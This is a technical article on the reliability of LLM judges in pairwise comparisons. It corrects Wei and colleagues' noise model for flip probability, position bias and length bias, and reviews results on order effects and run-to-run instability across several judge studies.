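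*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, on comparisons from political science. JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 identical replays, so its repeat disagreement was about 1.4%. Swapping the order changed 8.8% of its verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another, too many for random flips to explain. Its average position bias was only −0.036 in the first study and 0.003 in the second, so many of the order effects probably pointed in opposite directions. Subtracting the average bias would therefore correct almost nothing in the second study. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gives neither response an advantage from its position, whichever position the judge favors on that pair.

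## A model of flipping noise, and how to estimate it

Comparing swap disagreement with repeat disagreement shows how much order affects a judge, but not how accurate the judge would be without its randomness. Wei and colleagues estimate that accuracy with a simple model. They assume that the judge has a noise-free verdict on each pair of responses in each order, and that each run flips that verdict with a fixed probability. Their correction formula follows from this model, but their estimate of the flip probability is too high under it, by a factor of almost two when flips are rare.

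### From noise-free accuracy to observed accuracy

Let X be 1 if the noise-free verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Let Z be 1 if the verdict the developer sees matches the human label and 0 otherwise. With probability q, the verdict flips, so Z is the opposite of X.

An observed verdict can match the human label in two ways. The noise-free verdict may be right and not flip, or it may be wrong and flip. Adding the two probabilities gives:

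P(Z = 1) = (1 − q) × P(X = 1) + q × (1 − P(X = 1)) = (1 − 2q) × P(X = 1) + q

Solving for the noise-free accuracy gives:

P(X = 1) = (P(Z = 1) − q) / (1 − 2q)

Suppose a judge has a noise-free accuracy of 0.80 and flips 10% of its verdicts. It reaches the right verdict and keeps it on 72% of pairs, and flips a wrong verdict to the right one on another 2%, so its observed accuracy is 0.74. The inverse formula recovers the noise-free accuracy, (0.74 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.80.

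The effect is easier to see as a distance from chance:

P(Z = 1) − 0.5 = (1 − 2q) × (P(X = 1) − 0.5)

Noise pulls accuracy toward 50%, so it lowers the measured accuracy of a judge above 50% and raises that of a judge below it. At q = 0.5 every verdict is random, and X can't be recovered. The correction works only on averages, so it doesn't show which verdicts flipped.

### De-noised position bias

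Wei and colleagues define position bias as the judge's noise-free accuracy when the human choice comes first, minus its noise-free accuracy when the human choice comes second. A positive value means that the judge favors the first response. They estimate a separate flip probability for each order, because they found that self-consistency differed between the two. Let p be observed accuracy, with "first" and "second" marking the place of the human choice:

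position bias = (p_first − q_first)/(1 − 2q_first) − (p_second − q_second)/(1 − 2q_second)

If the flip probability q is the same in both orders, the bias corrected for noise is the raw difference in accuracy between the orders divided by 1 − 2q. With q = 0.05, a raw difference of 0.09 becomes 0.10, so noise had slightly reduced the measured bias.

If the flip probability differs between the two orders, noise can create an apparent bias where there is none. Suppose a judge has a noise-free accuracy of 0.80 in both orders, but q is 0.05 in one and 0.15 in the other. The observed accuracies are then 0.77 and 0.71, a difference of 0.06, which the formula corrects to zero.

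Wei and colleagues argue that the de-noised figure equals the share of pairs on which the judge picks whichever response is in its favored position. In their proof, they treat any lean toward the other position as noise. That assumption is too strong for judges such as JEV, which seem to lean toward the first response on some pairs and the second on others. In general, the figure is the share of pairs with a lean toward the first response minus the share with a lean toward the second.

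### Three steps and five runs

The procedure for estimating position bias is:

1. Judge every pair once in each order, and compute the accuracy for each order.
2. Repeat the same prompts until there are K runs in each order, and estimate each order's flip probability from how often the runs disagree. Wei and colleagues used K = 5.
3. Put the accuracies and flip probabilities into the position bias formula.

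Each of their datasets had 1,000 pairs in five random splits of 200. To save money when comparing the 54 judges, they did the repeated runs on only one split, which takes 3,600 calls per judge instead of 10,000.

### The estimator measures repeat disagreement

The trouble is in step 2. Suppose that on one pair, k of the K runs match the human label. If we draw two of those runs at random, the chance that both match the label is k(k − 1)/(K(K − 1)). The chance that both miss it is (K − k)(K − k − 1)/(K(K − 1)). The published estimate of q is 1 minus the sum of these, averaged over all pairs. For a single pair it simplifies to:

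2k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

This is the probability that two of the runs disagree.

| Runs matching the label, out of 5 | Published estimate of q for that pair |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.6 |

If one of the five runs on a pair disagrees with the other four, the estimated flip probability is 0.4, though the natural guess is 0.2. If two runs disagree with the other three, the estimate is 0.6, which would mean that the judge departs from its own noise-free verdict more than half the time.

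The estimator therefore gives repeat disagreement, D. Under the model, two runs disagree when exactly one of them flips:

D = 2q(1 − q)

When q is 0.05, D is 0.095. To get from D back to q, solve the quadratic equation and take the smaller root:

q = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

Wei and colleagues do not take this last step, though it follows from their model. They describe a judge's self-consistency both as 1 − q and as the probability that its judgments agree across identical inputs. These are different quantities under the model, because a run matches the noise-free verdict with probability 1 − q, while two runs match each other with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q).

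The first version of the paper, from August 2024, and the later one use the same estimator. The revision did correct the main text, which had swapped the labels of the two orders' flip probabilities. Wei and colleagues have released code. Anyone reusing it should check how it computes q, because it could differ from the formula in the paper.

### How much the slip matters

In one of their tests, GPT-3.5-turbo had a self-consistency of 0.78 on summaries at temperature 0.7, so D was 0.22. Suppose a judge with the same D has an observed accuracy of 0.65 (an invented figure).

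| | Published recipe | Consistent with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip probability | 0.22 | (1 − √0.56)/2 = 0.126 |
| Corrected accuracy | (0.65 − 0.22)/0.56 = 0.768 | (0.65 − 0.126)/0.748 = 0.700 |
| Repeat disagreement this would produce | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The last row is a useful check. If the judge flipped 22% of its verdicts, two runs would disagree 34% of the time, not 22%.

With more noise, the published recipe can give impossible results. If D were 0.40 and observed accuracy were still 0.65, the recipe would give a corrected accuracy of 1.25, while the consistent formula would give 0.84.

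The recipe overstates position bias by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2D) when both orders have the same D. Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0.1, where D was between about 0.01 and 0.09 for the judges in their temperature test. At those levels the overstatement is between 1% and 11%, so it shouldn't change any broad conclusion.

It matters more if noise differs a lot between the orders. For the earlier judge, with a noise-free accuracy of 0.80 in both orders and flip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, the published recipe would use 0.095 and 0.255 as the flip probabilities. The corrected accuracies would be 0.833 and 0.929, for a position bias of about −0.10, so a judge with no position bias would appear to favor the second response.

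### Where D is the right number

Some corrections need D itself. Consider whether the judge prefers the same response in both orders. Noise changes the answer when exactly one of the two verdicts flips, which has probability 2q(1 − q) = D. So the formula for accuracy also works for swap disagreement, with D in place of q:

noise-free swap disagreement = (swap disagreement − D) / (1 − 2D)

GPT-4 on MT-Bench had a swap disagreement of about 0.18 and a repeat disagreement of about 0.06. These rates imply that, without randomness, the order of the answers would decide its verdict on 0.12/0.88, or about 14%, of pairs.

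*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of AI judges of safety, also uses D directly. It averages disagreement over every pair of identical reruns, calls the result jitter, and reports how far other changes in verdict exceed it. It avoids the problem with q because it never treats jitter as a flip probability. In one of its tests, going from three reruns to six changed the estimated jitter by at most 0.4 percentage points, so a few reruns over many items can be enough to estimate an average.

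### One flip probability for every pair

The model uses the same q for every pair presented in the same order. This is probably unrealistic, because a judge should change its verdict more often when the two responses are nearly equal.

A pilot by Ayyagari allows a rough check of whether the flip probability varies between prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers to 50 Arena-Hard prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. All ten runs agreed on 40 prompts, and repeat disagreement over the whole set was 6.4%. If the flip probability were the same for every prompt, it would be about 3.3%. The runs would then be unanimous on about 36 prompts, close to the actual 40. On most of the remaining prompts, only one run in ten would differ, so repeat disagreement on the remaining prompts would average about 22%. Ayyagari measured 32.2% on the 10 prompts where the runs were not unanimous. The comparison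 is approximate because the judge could also declare ties, but it suggests that the noise was concentrated on a few prompts.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has stronger evidence that q varies between questions. Over 50 trials per question, the flip rate averaged 14%, but the highest was 56%. A gap that large would be very unlikely if every question had the same q.

Uneven noise across pairs reduces the error in the published estimator. If a judge decides by coin toss on 44% of pairs and always gives the same answer on the rest, q and D are both 0.5 on the coin-toss pairs and both 0 on the others. The average q then equals the average D, as the published estimator assumes.

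More generally, if no pair has a q above 0.5, the average flip probability lies between (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 and D. It equals the lower bound when all pairs are equally noisy and the upper bound when all the noise comes from pairs with q = 0.5. The corrected accuracy in the earlier example could therefore be anywhere from 0.700 to 0.768, if flips are unrelated to whether the noise-free verdict is right.

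These two extremes look the same in a single run, but not over five:

| | Every pair has q = 0.126 | Coin toss on 44% of pairs, no noise on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy, one run | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Repeat disagreement | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Pairs with five identical verdicts | 51% | 59% |
| Accuracy of the majority of five runs | 0.69 | 0.65 |

For the judge that tosses coins, 0.768 is the accuracy on the 56% of pairs where it has a steady verdict. Voting can't reach that accuracy on the whole dataset, because the judge has no steady verdict to recover on the other 44%. Majority-vote accuracy is therefore a better guide than either formula to what more runs would achieve. Anyone who has done five runs to estimate q already has the data to compute that accuracy, though 200 pairs are barely enough to tell 0.69 from 0.65.

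### Flips that depend on whether the judge is right

The model also assumes that right and wrong verdicts flip equally often. Wei and colleagues say that this assumption "needs further investigation". It is doubtful because the pairs on which a judge disagrees with people probably include many close ones, where its verdicts should flip most often.

Suppose a judge's noise-free accuracy is 0.70, and it flips 5% of its right verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones. Its observed accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725, so noise makes the judge look more accurate. D, the rate at which two runs disagree, is about 0.16. The consistent formula raises the estimate from 0.725 to 0.774, and the published recipe raises it to 0.833, both further from the noise-free 0.70.

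If the two flip probabilities are known, the fix is simple:

P(X = 1) = (P(Z = 1) − q_wrong) / (1 − q_right − q_wrong)

To estimate them, a developer could treat the majority verdict over many runs as X and measure how often single runs differ from it, separately for pairs where the majority matches the human label and pairs where it doesn't. With only five runs, the majority verdict sometimes differs from X, especially on the noisiest pairs. Win rates have a similar problem when a judge errs more often in favor of one system.

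### Measuring q on one split

The assumption that q estimated from one split of 200 pairs holds for all 1,000 seems the least worrying. The splits are random samples from the same dataset, so their true noise levels should be similar. For a judge with D around 0.08, five runs on 200 pairs give an estimate of D that is usually within about 0.025 of the true value. With an observed accuracy of 0.65, an error that large would shift the corrected accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

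The published uncertainties are slightly too small. Wei and colleagues report the standard deviation of each bias measure across the five splits, but they use the same estimate of q for every split, so the standard deviation doesn't include the error in q.

Reusing q for a different dataset or at a later date would be riskier. At temperature 0.1, GPT-3.5-turbo's repeat disagreement was about twice as high on summaries as on chat. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested six reruns, it collected a fresh set of three for comparison, to allow for model updates.

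### Correcting Acc_both

Noise affects Acc_both differently from ordinary accuracy, because Acc_both depends on two verdicts. Without noise, the judge can be right in both orders, right only when the human choice is first, right only when it is second, or wrong in both. If q is the same in both orders, we can combine the two outcomes where the judge is right in only one order.

Suppose the noise-free shares are 0.70 right in both, 0.10 right in one and 0.20 wrong in both, and q is 0.05.

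| Noise-free outcome | Share of pairs | Chance of appearing right in both | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.6318 |
| Right in one order | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.0048 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0.20 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Observed Acc_both | | | 0.637 |

A pair that is right in both orders stops counting towards Acc_both if either judgment flips, so a flip probability of 5% lowers Acc_both by more than six percentage points. The two-outcome formula would give (0.637 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.652, which recovers only a quarter of the loss.

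The right correction is still short. For one verdict, Z − q averages 1 − 2q when the noise-free verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong. Multiply Z − q for one order by Z − q for the other. If the flips in the two orders are independent, the product averages (1 − 2q)² when the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. Expanding the product and averaging over all pairs gives:

noise-free Acc_both = (Acc_both − 2q × Acc_random + q²) / (1 − 2q)²

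In the example, the observed Acc_random is 0.725, and the formula gives (0.637 − 0.0725 + 0.0025)/0.81 = 0.70. If q differs between the orders, the same derivation works with a separate q for each order.

Wei and colleagues report Acc_both without correcting it for noise. This is reasonable, because a developer who runs the judge once in each order gets the observed accuracy, not the noise-free one. But it means their accuracy figures include noise, while their bias figures are meant to exclude it. For their best judge of summaries, built on GPT-4o, the four-outcome correction would raise Acc_both from 0.667 to about 0.69.

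### The wrong formula for length bias

They do correct Acc_both when they measure length bias, which they define as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer response minus its accuracy when people did not. Using Acc_both is sensible because it excludes pairs on which the judge was right only because of the order. But they then apply the two-outcome formula, estimating q as the rate at which repeated runs differ on whether the judge was right in both orders.

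The two-outcome formula holds only if flips are equally likely whatever the noise-free outcome. The definition of Acc_both violates this condition. With q = 0.05, a pair that is right in both orders stops counting as such 9.75% of the time, while a pair that is wrong in both orders starts counting as right in both only 0.25% of the time.

A hypothetical judge has q = 0.05. When people preferred the longer response, it is right in both orders on 80% of pairs, right in one order on 10% and wrong in both on 10%. When people preferred the shorter response, it is right in both orders on 50% of pairs, right in one order on 10% and wrong in both on 40%.

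| | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free Acc_both | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| Observed Acc_both | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.27 |
| Published correction | 0.825 | 0.446 | 0.38 |

Here the uncorrected figure is closer to the truth than the corrected one. With q = 0.015, closer to GPT-4o's noise level, the published correction would give 0.32, so its error is small for less noisy judges.

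### Testing the model with temperature

Wei and colleagues also ran their judges at several temperatures, and we can use the results to test the whole model. If a higher temperature adds noise but does not change the noise-free verdicts, the noise measured at each temperature should predict how far Acc_both falls.

GPT-3.5-turbo on summaries is the best example because its noise rose the most. Its repeat disagreement, averaged over the two orders, rose from 0.084 at temperature 0.1 to 0.224 at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0.1, its Acc_both was about 0.55 and its Acc_random was about 0.67. From these values we can calculate the noise-free shares and then add the noise measured at 0.7.

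| | q at 0.1 | q at 0.7 | Acc_both at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, with q = D | 0.084 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| Predicted, with q = (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 | 0.044 | 0.129 | 0.47 |
| Measured | | | 0.50 |

The consistent estimate of q predicts the result better than the published estimate, but it still predicts too large a fall in Acc_both. Uneven noise would explain this. If most of the extra flips happened on pairs where the judge was already not reliably right in both orders, they would lower Acc_both only slightly. This test also can't rule out that a higher temperature changed some of the noise-free verdicts.

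## GPT judges on summaries and chat: what 54 combinations of model and prompt showed

Wei and colleagues built their noise model to help researchers choose a judge. They tested 54 judges, combining GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo with 8 prompt templates for summaries and 10 for chat. Even the best judge was right in both orders on only 67% of summary pairs and 62% of chat pairs, and the choice of template sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. All three models are old now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the paper doesn't mention that most of the judges in its published tables leaned toward the first response on some pairs and toward the second on others, which its account of position bias rules out.

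### The pairs and the templates

The summaries came from TL;DR, a dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The chat pairs came from HH-RLHF-Helpfulness, the source of the basketball example. Wei and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, with only one pair per post or conversation.

One example shows how hard these choices can be. A 17-year-old writes that a school told their parents about a secret relationship. People chose a vague summary, which says only that the writer is in "a sticky situation" with the girlfriend, the parents and the school. The rejected summary explains what happened but blames the school for an insult that came from the parents. A judge that favors detail and misses the error would choose that one instead.

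Each template came from a 2023 or 2024 paper that had used it for pairwise comparison, and Wei and colleagues name it after that paper's first author. "Rafailov" is the template from the original paper on direct preference optimization, and "Zheng" is the one from the MT-Bench paper, with the tie option removed. Wei and colleagues publish full figures for each model's five best templates on each dataset, 30 judges in all.

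They left out GPT-4, then the most common judge in this kind of research, because GPT-4o seemed to judge about as well in early trials and cost four to six times less. It isn't clear which version of GPT-4o they used. The first version of the paper dates the latest checkpoint to May 13, 2024, and the revision dates it to August 6, but the results in the main tables are the same.

### Temperature

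Before comparing templates, Wei and colleagues ran each model five times on each pair, in each order, at five temperatures. Self-consistency in this table is 1 minus repeat disagreement, averaged over the two orders. All figures are for the Rafailov template.

| Model and data | Self-consistency at 0.0 | At 0.1 | At 0.7 | Acc_both at 0.0 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, summaries | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.665 | 0.657 |
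| GPT-4o-mini, summaries | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.631 | 0.622 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, summaries | 0.942 | 0.916 | 0.776 | 0.554 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o, chat | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.924 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chat | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.589 | 0.585 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, chat | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.877 | 0.371 | 0.382 |

No model was fully consistent, even at temperature zero. Raising the temperature to 0.7 more than doubled how often GPT-4o's judgments changed between repeated runs, but barely changed its accuracy. Only GPT-3.5-turbo on summaries lost much accuracy at the higher temperature.

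Self-consistency predicted accuracy poorly. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself less than GPT-4o on summaries but was less accurate. GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent on chat than on summaries, yet its Acc_both was far lower on chat. This is probably because the order of the responses decided many of its chat verdicts, as it did with several other templates.

Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for everything else, to show that their method works when the judge's temperature is above zero. Raising the temperature from zero had almost no effect on GPT-4o, but it increased GPT-3.5-turbo's repeat disagreement on summaries from about 6% to about 8%.

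### Templates

This table gives Acc_both for the templates with the most complete results.

| Data and template | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Rafailov | 0.667 | 0.631 | 0.547 |
| Summaries, Chen | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.516 |
| Summaries, Guo | 0.655 | 0.619 | 0.566 |
| Summaries, Liusie | 0.632 | 0.563 | 0.496 |
| Chat, Guo | 0.618 | 0.602 | 0.506 |
| Chat, Xu | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.386 |
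| Chat, Bai | 0.603 | 0.576 | 0.458 |
| Chat, Zeng | 0.580 | 0.587 | 0.536 |
| Chat, Rafailov | 0.575 | 0.594 | 0.369 |

The chat figures for the Rafailov template with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo come from the temperature test, because the template did not rank in the top five for either model.

A chat template that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Xu was GPT-4o's second-best template, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.386 with it, 22 points below GPT-4o. With Zeng, GPT-3.5-turbo trailed GPT-4o by 4 points, less than the 17 points it gained by switching from Rafailov to Zeng. GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest of the three models to run, beat GPT-4o with two of the five chat templates.

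The table shows mostly good templates, but several of the 54 judges had an Acc_both below 0.2, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from tossing a coin. A judge can only score that badly by choosing by position on many pairs, or by reliably preferring what people rejected.

The top scores are too close to rank reliably. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an Acc_both near 0.66 is about 0.015, and GPT-4o's three best templates for summaries score within 0.012 of each other. The top score is probably slightly too high, since it is the highest of 24 on the same data.

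The well-known MT-Bench template did poorly and did not reach GPT-4o's top five on either dataset. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.516 with it on summaries, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.423 with it on chat. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues removed its tie option, and because it was written for general questions, not summaries.

Telling the judge to avoid position bias did not eliminate it either. The Wang template for summaries (from a different Wang than the 2023 study of ChatGPT and Vicuna) includes instructions to avoid position bias and not be influenced by length. The Rafailov template includes neither. GPT-4o had a position bias of 0.108 with Wang and 0.022 with Rafailov, and GPT-3.5-turbo had 0.240 and 0.049. The templates differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the instruction is useless.

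These templates differ in criteria and format as well as wording, so we can't tell from the results how much wording alone matters. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this with 25 judges. They gave each judge the same item under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording, and ran each instruction twice. They then compared the judge's agreement between the two wordings with its agreement between repeat runs of the same prompt.

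Rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, but the loss reached the size they had set as practically meaningful on only two. The loss was largest when judges rated coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest. Wording therefore probably explains only part of the spread in Wei and colleagues' pairwise results.

### Length

Wei and colleagues found that every judge favored longer responses more than people did, and the effect was larger on chat than on summaries. Among the judges with published figures, length bias ranged from 0.029 for GPT-4o with the Xu prompt to 0.581 for GPT-3.5-turbo with the Zheng prompt, both on chat. Their noise correction somewhat overstates the larger values.

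A judge can be among the most accurate and still have a severe length bias. GPT-4o-mini with the Rafailov prompt had the fifth-best Acc_both on chat (0.594) and a length bias of 0.463. Since people preferred the longer response in 55.5% of the chat pairs, these figures imply that the judge was right in both orders on about 80% of the pairs where people preferred the longer response, but on about 34% of the others. A researcher who used it to compare two training methods would tend to pick the one that produced longer answers. GPT-4o with the Xu prompt had a similar Acc_both (0.610) and would be a much safer choice.

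Wei and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the makers of these models trained them too hard on human preferences, which often favor length. Newer judges still favor length on average. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, twelve judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%.

GPT-4o does not seem to reward padding alone. A 2026 paper by Sadman Kabir Soumik, *Judging the Judges* (the same title as the study by Shi and colleagues), paired answers with versions expanded to almost three times the length, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. GPT-4o may mainly favor the extra detail that longer answers usually contain.

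### Order effects that the average hides

Wei and colleagues report position bias but not swap disagreement. We can calculate swap disagreement for all 30 judges as 2 × (Acc_random − Acc_both) and split it by direction.

Swap disagreement is the sum of two shares, the pairs on which the judge picks the first response both times and those on which it picks the second. Their difference is the difference between the two single-order accuracies, so:

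share picking first both times = (swap disagreement + accuracy difference) / 2

share picking second both times = (swap disagreement − accuracy difference) / 2

The published position bias is this accuracy difference after the noise correction. We can undo the correction by multiplying the published figure by 1 − 2D, where D is repeat disagreement. The calculations here use each model's D from the temperature test, measured at temperature 0.1 with the Rafailov template.

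| Judge | Published position bias | Swap disagreement | Picked first both times | Picked second both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Guo, chat | −0.005 | 0.15 | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Rafailov, summaries | 0.022 | 0.14 | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Xu, chat | 0.036 | 0.20 | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Guo, summaries | −0.140 | 0.16 | 1% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Xu, chat | 0.488 | 0.47 | 46% | 1% |

The last three columns were calculated from rounded tables and are not published results. The random draw in Acc_random could easily change swap disagreement by 0.02, or by 0.04 for the last judge.

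On chat, GPT-4o with the Guo prompt changed its preference on about 15% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Its position bias was only −0.005 because these changes were split almost evenly between the two directions. By contrast, nearly all of the order-dependent verdicts from GPT-3.5-turbo with the Xu prompt favored the first response.

Ranking judges by position bias can therefore put them in the wrong order. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini with Xu had about a quarter of the position bias of GPT-4o with Guo, but its preference changed more often after a swap. When the average bias is near zero, always showing one system's responses first should not give that system much of an advantage overall, but the average is a poor guide to whether a single verdict would change after a swap.

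### Noise does not explain it

The paper's proof treats any position bias opposite to a judge's usual one as flipping noise. GPT-4o with the Rafailov prompt picked the second response both times on 6% of summary pairs, and under the proof those choices would have to be random flips.

That assumption is very unlikely to hold. Repeating an identical prompt changed this judge's verdict only 3% of the time, while swapping the order of the responses changed its preference 14% of the time. If the assumption held, a position bias of 0.022 and a repeat disagreement of 3% should have produced a swap disagreement of about 5%.

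There is also a test that doesn't depend on a single flip probability. Swap disagreement minus repeat disagreement equals the average squared order effect. No order effect is larger than 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. And if every effect runs in the same direction, their average size is just the size of the accuracy difference between the two orders. So if order effects run only one way:

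swap disagreement − repeat disagreement ≤ size of the accuracy difference

For GPT-4o with the Rafailov prompt on summaries, the left side is 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11 and the right side is 0.02, so the judge fails the test by a wide margin. It must therefore have leaned toward the first response on at least 6% of pairs and toward the second on at least 4%. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison of repeats and swaps from Shi and colleagues, because here both rates come from the same 1,000 pairs.

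The left side exceeds the right by more than 0.04 for 23 of the 30 judges. For three more, the excess is about 0.02 or less, which could be chance. Only four judges pass: GPT-4o with the Guo prompt and GPT-3.5-turbo with the Chen prompt on summaries, and GPT-3.5-turbo with the Zheng prompt and with the Xu prompt on chat. All four have an average position bias of at least 0.14 in absolute value.

Most of these calculations use a D measured with a different template. This is their main weakness, because a template that made a judge much noisier could change its result. But the noise would have to be far greater. GPT-4o with the Guo template on chat would pass only if its repeat disagreement were about 0.15. With the Rafailov template it was about 0.04, rising to 0.08 at temperature 0.7.

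The first version of the paper acknowledged that the accuracy of its metrics had not been thoroughly investigated, because this would take extensive human assessment. The revision omits that acknowledgement. This particular assumption can be checked without new human labels, using the accuracies and repeated runs already collected.

### Position bias and accuracy

Wei and colleagues also found that judges with more position bias had lower Acc_both. Part of this link is arithmetic. Acc_both equals Acc_random minus half of swap disagreement, and swap disagreement is at least as large as the accuracy difference between the orders, so a judge with a large position bias must have an Acc_both well below its Acc_random. In the revision, they suggest that better judges also understand the responses better and so choose more consistently, which may be true.

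On chat, GPT-3.5-turbo had a position bias of 0.317 with Bai and 0.013 with Zeng. Its Acc_both was 0.458 with Bai and 0.536 with Zeng, but its Acc_random was nearly the same with both.

### Average bias in newer judges

Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that position bias is now negligible. The test used 50 pairs of identical responses and allowed ties, so a judge could easily avoid choosing. It also averaged the results, so biases in opposite directions would cancel out.

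Soumik also cites an early version of JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges nearly always answered A in pairwise tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn an early version that put the correct response first in every pair. If Soumik cites that version, a perfect judge would also have answered A every time.

*PRIMEAPE* found a larger effect. Its twelve judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. They picked whichever response came first in 15.0% and whichever came second in 4.2%, and the rest presumably involved ties. These are averages over all the judges, so the 4.2% could come from a few judges that favor the second position or from individual judges that favor the first position in some comparisons and the second in others.

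*BayesJudge* (2026) gives separate counts for three judges of news summaries. Among the pairs where order affected the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second response both times on 794 and the first both times on one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The one-way assumption fits Claude Haiku 4.5 almost perfectly on this data, so its average bias summarizes its order effects well. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average would hide more than half of its order effects.

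## Asking the same question fifty times: how unstable single verdicts are

Five runs per prompt are enough to estimate how often a judge disagrees with itself on average, but they only roughly show how stable its verdict is on any one pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge each of 29 pairs 50 times, at OpenAI's default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict.

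Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o for each question. When the judges scored each response separately out of 10, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4. In the comparisons, the judge could answer A, B or tie.

Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials that did not give the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (trials giving the most common verdict / all trials)

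| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Pairs that never flipped | 11 of 29 | 14 of 29 |

The last row comes from the question-by-question results in the appendix. The main text gives 8 and 10, apparently by mistake.

The medians are far below the means because a few pairs produced most of the flips. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were close to a coin toss on four pairs, with flip rates of 44% or 46%. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate on one pair could reach 56% only because there were three options. Its most common verdict on that pair was a tie, in 22 of the 50 trials.

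The two judges were mostly unstable on different pairs. Each had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20%, but they shared only two of these, which is about what chance would produce. With 29 pairs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can't reliably find one judge's unstable pairs by running another.

Yagubyan writes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. This is too low, because the flip rate measures how often a trial differs from the majority verdict, while a rerun changes the verdict whenever it disagrees with the first trial. If a pair has flip rate f, two trials disagree with probability at least 2f(1 − f). Averaged over the 29 pairs, this lower bound is about 18% for each judge, or nearly one in five.

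### Noise or order?

These figures may not measure repeat disagreement alone, because Yagubyan reports randomizing the order of the responses across trials. Two trials then have the same order half the time and opposite orders half the time, so their disagreement is the average of repeat and swap disagreement. Using the earlier notation, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the judge picks a given response when it comes first and second:

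disagreement between trials in random order = repeat disagreement + (*a* − *b*)²/2

A judge with no randomness that always picked the first response would have a flip rate near 50%.

This assumes that the script converted each letter back to the response it stood for, which Yagubyan doesn't specify. If it had counted raw letters, a judge with a firm preference would have flipped between A and B about half the time. That fits the results poorly, because GPT-4o-mini would then have to have chosen purely by position on the 11 pairs where it never flipped.

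The order may also never have changed. Yagubyan describes response A both as the one shown first and as the one from GPT-4o-mini, and both can be true in every trial only if the order was fixed. If so, the flip rates would measure only noise. The code and data are public, so anyone who relies on these figures can check the order.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's finding on position bias. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first response, but acknowledges that it could also be a preference for GPT-4o-mini's own answers.

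At temperature zero, with ten trials per pair, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers. Order effects could also explain them. All of GPT-4.1-mini's flips were on seven pairs, which had an average flip rate of about 33%. If order alone had decided the verdicts on those pairs, ten trials in random order would have given an average of about 38%.

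### Why temperature zero is not enough

Servers introduce some variation of their own, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the clearest account. It starts by explaining that computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

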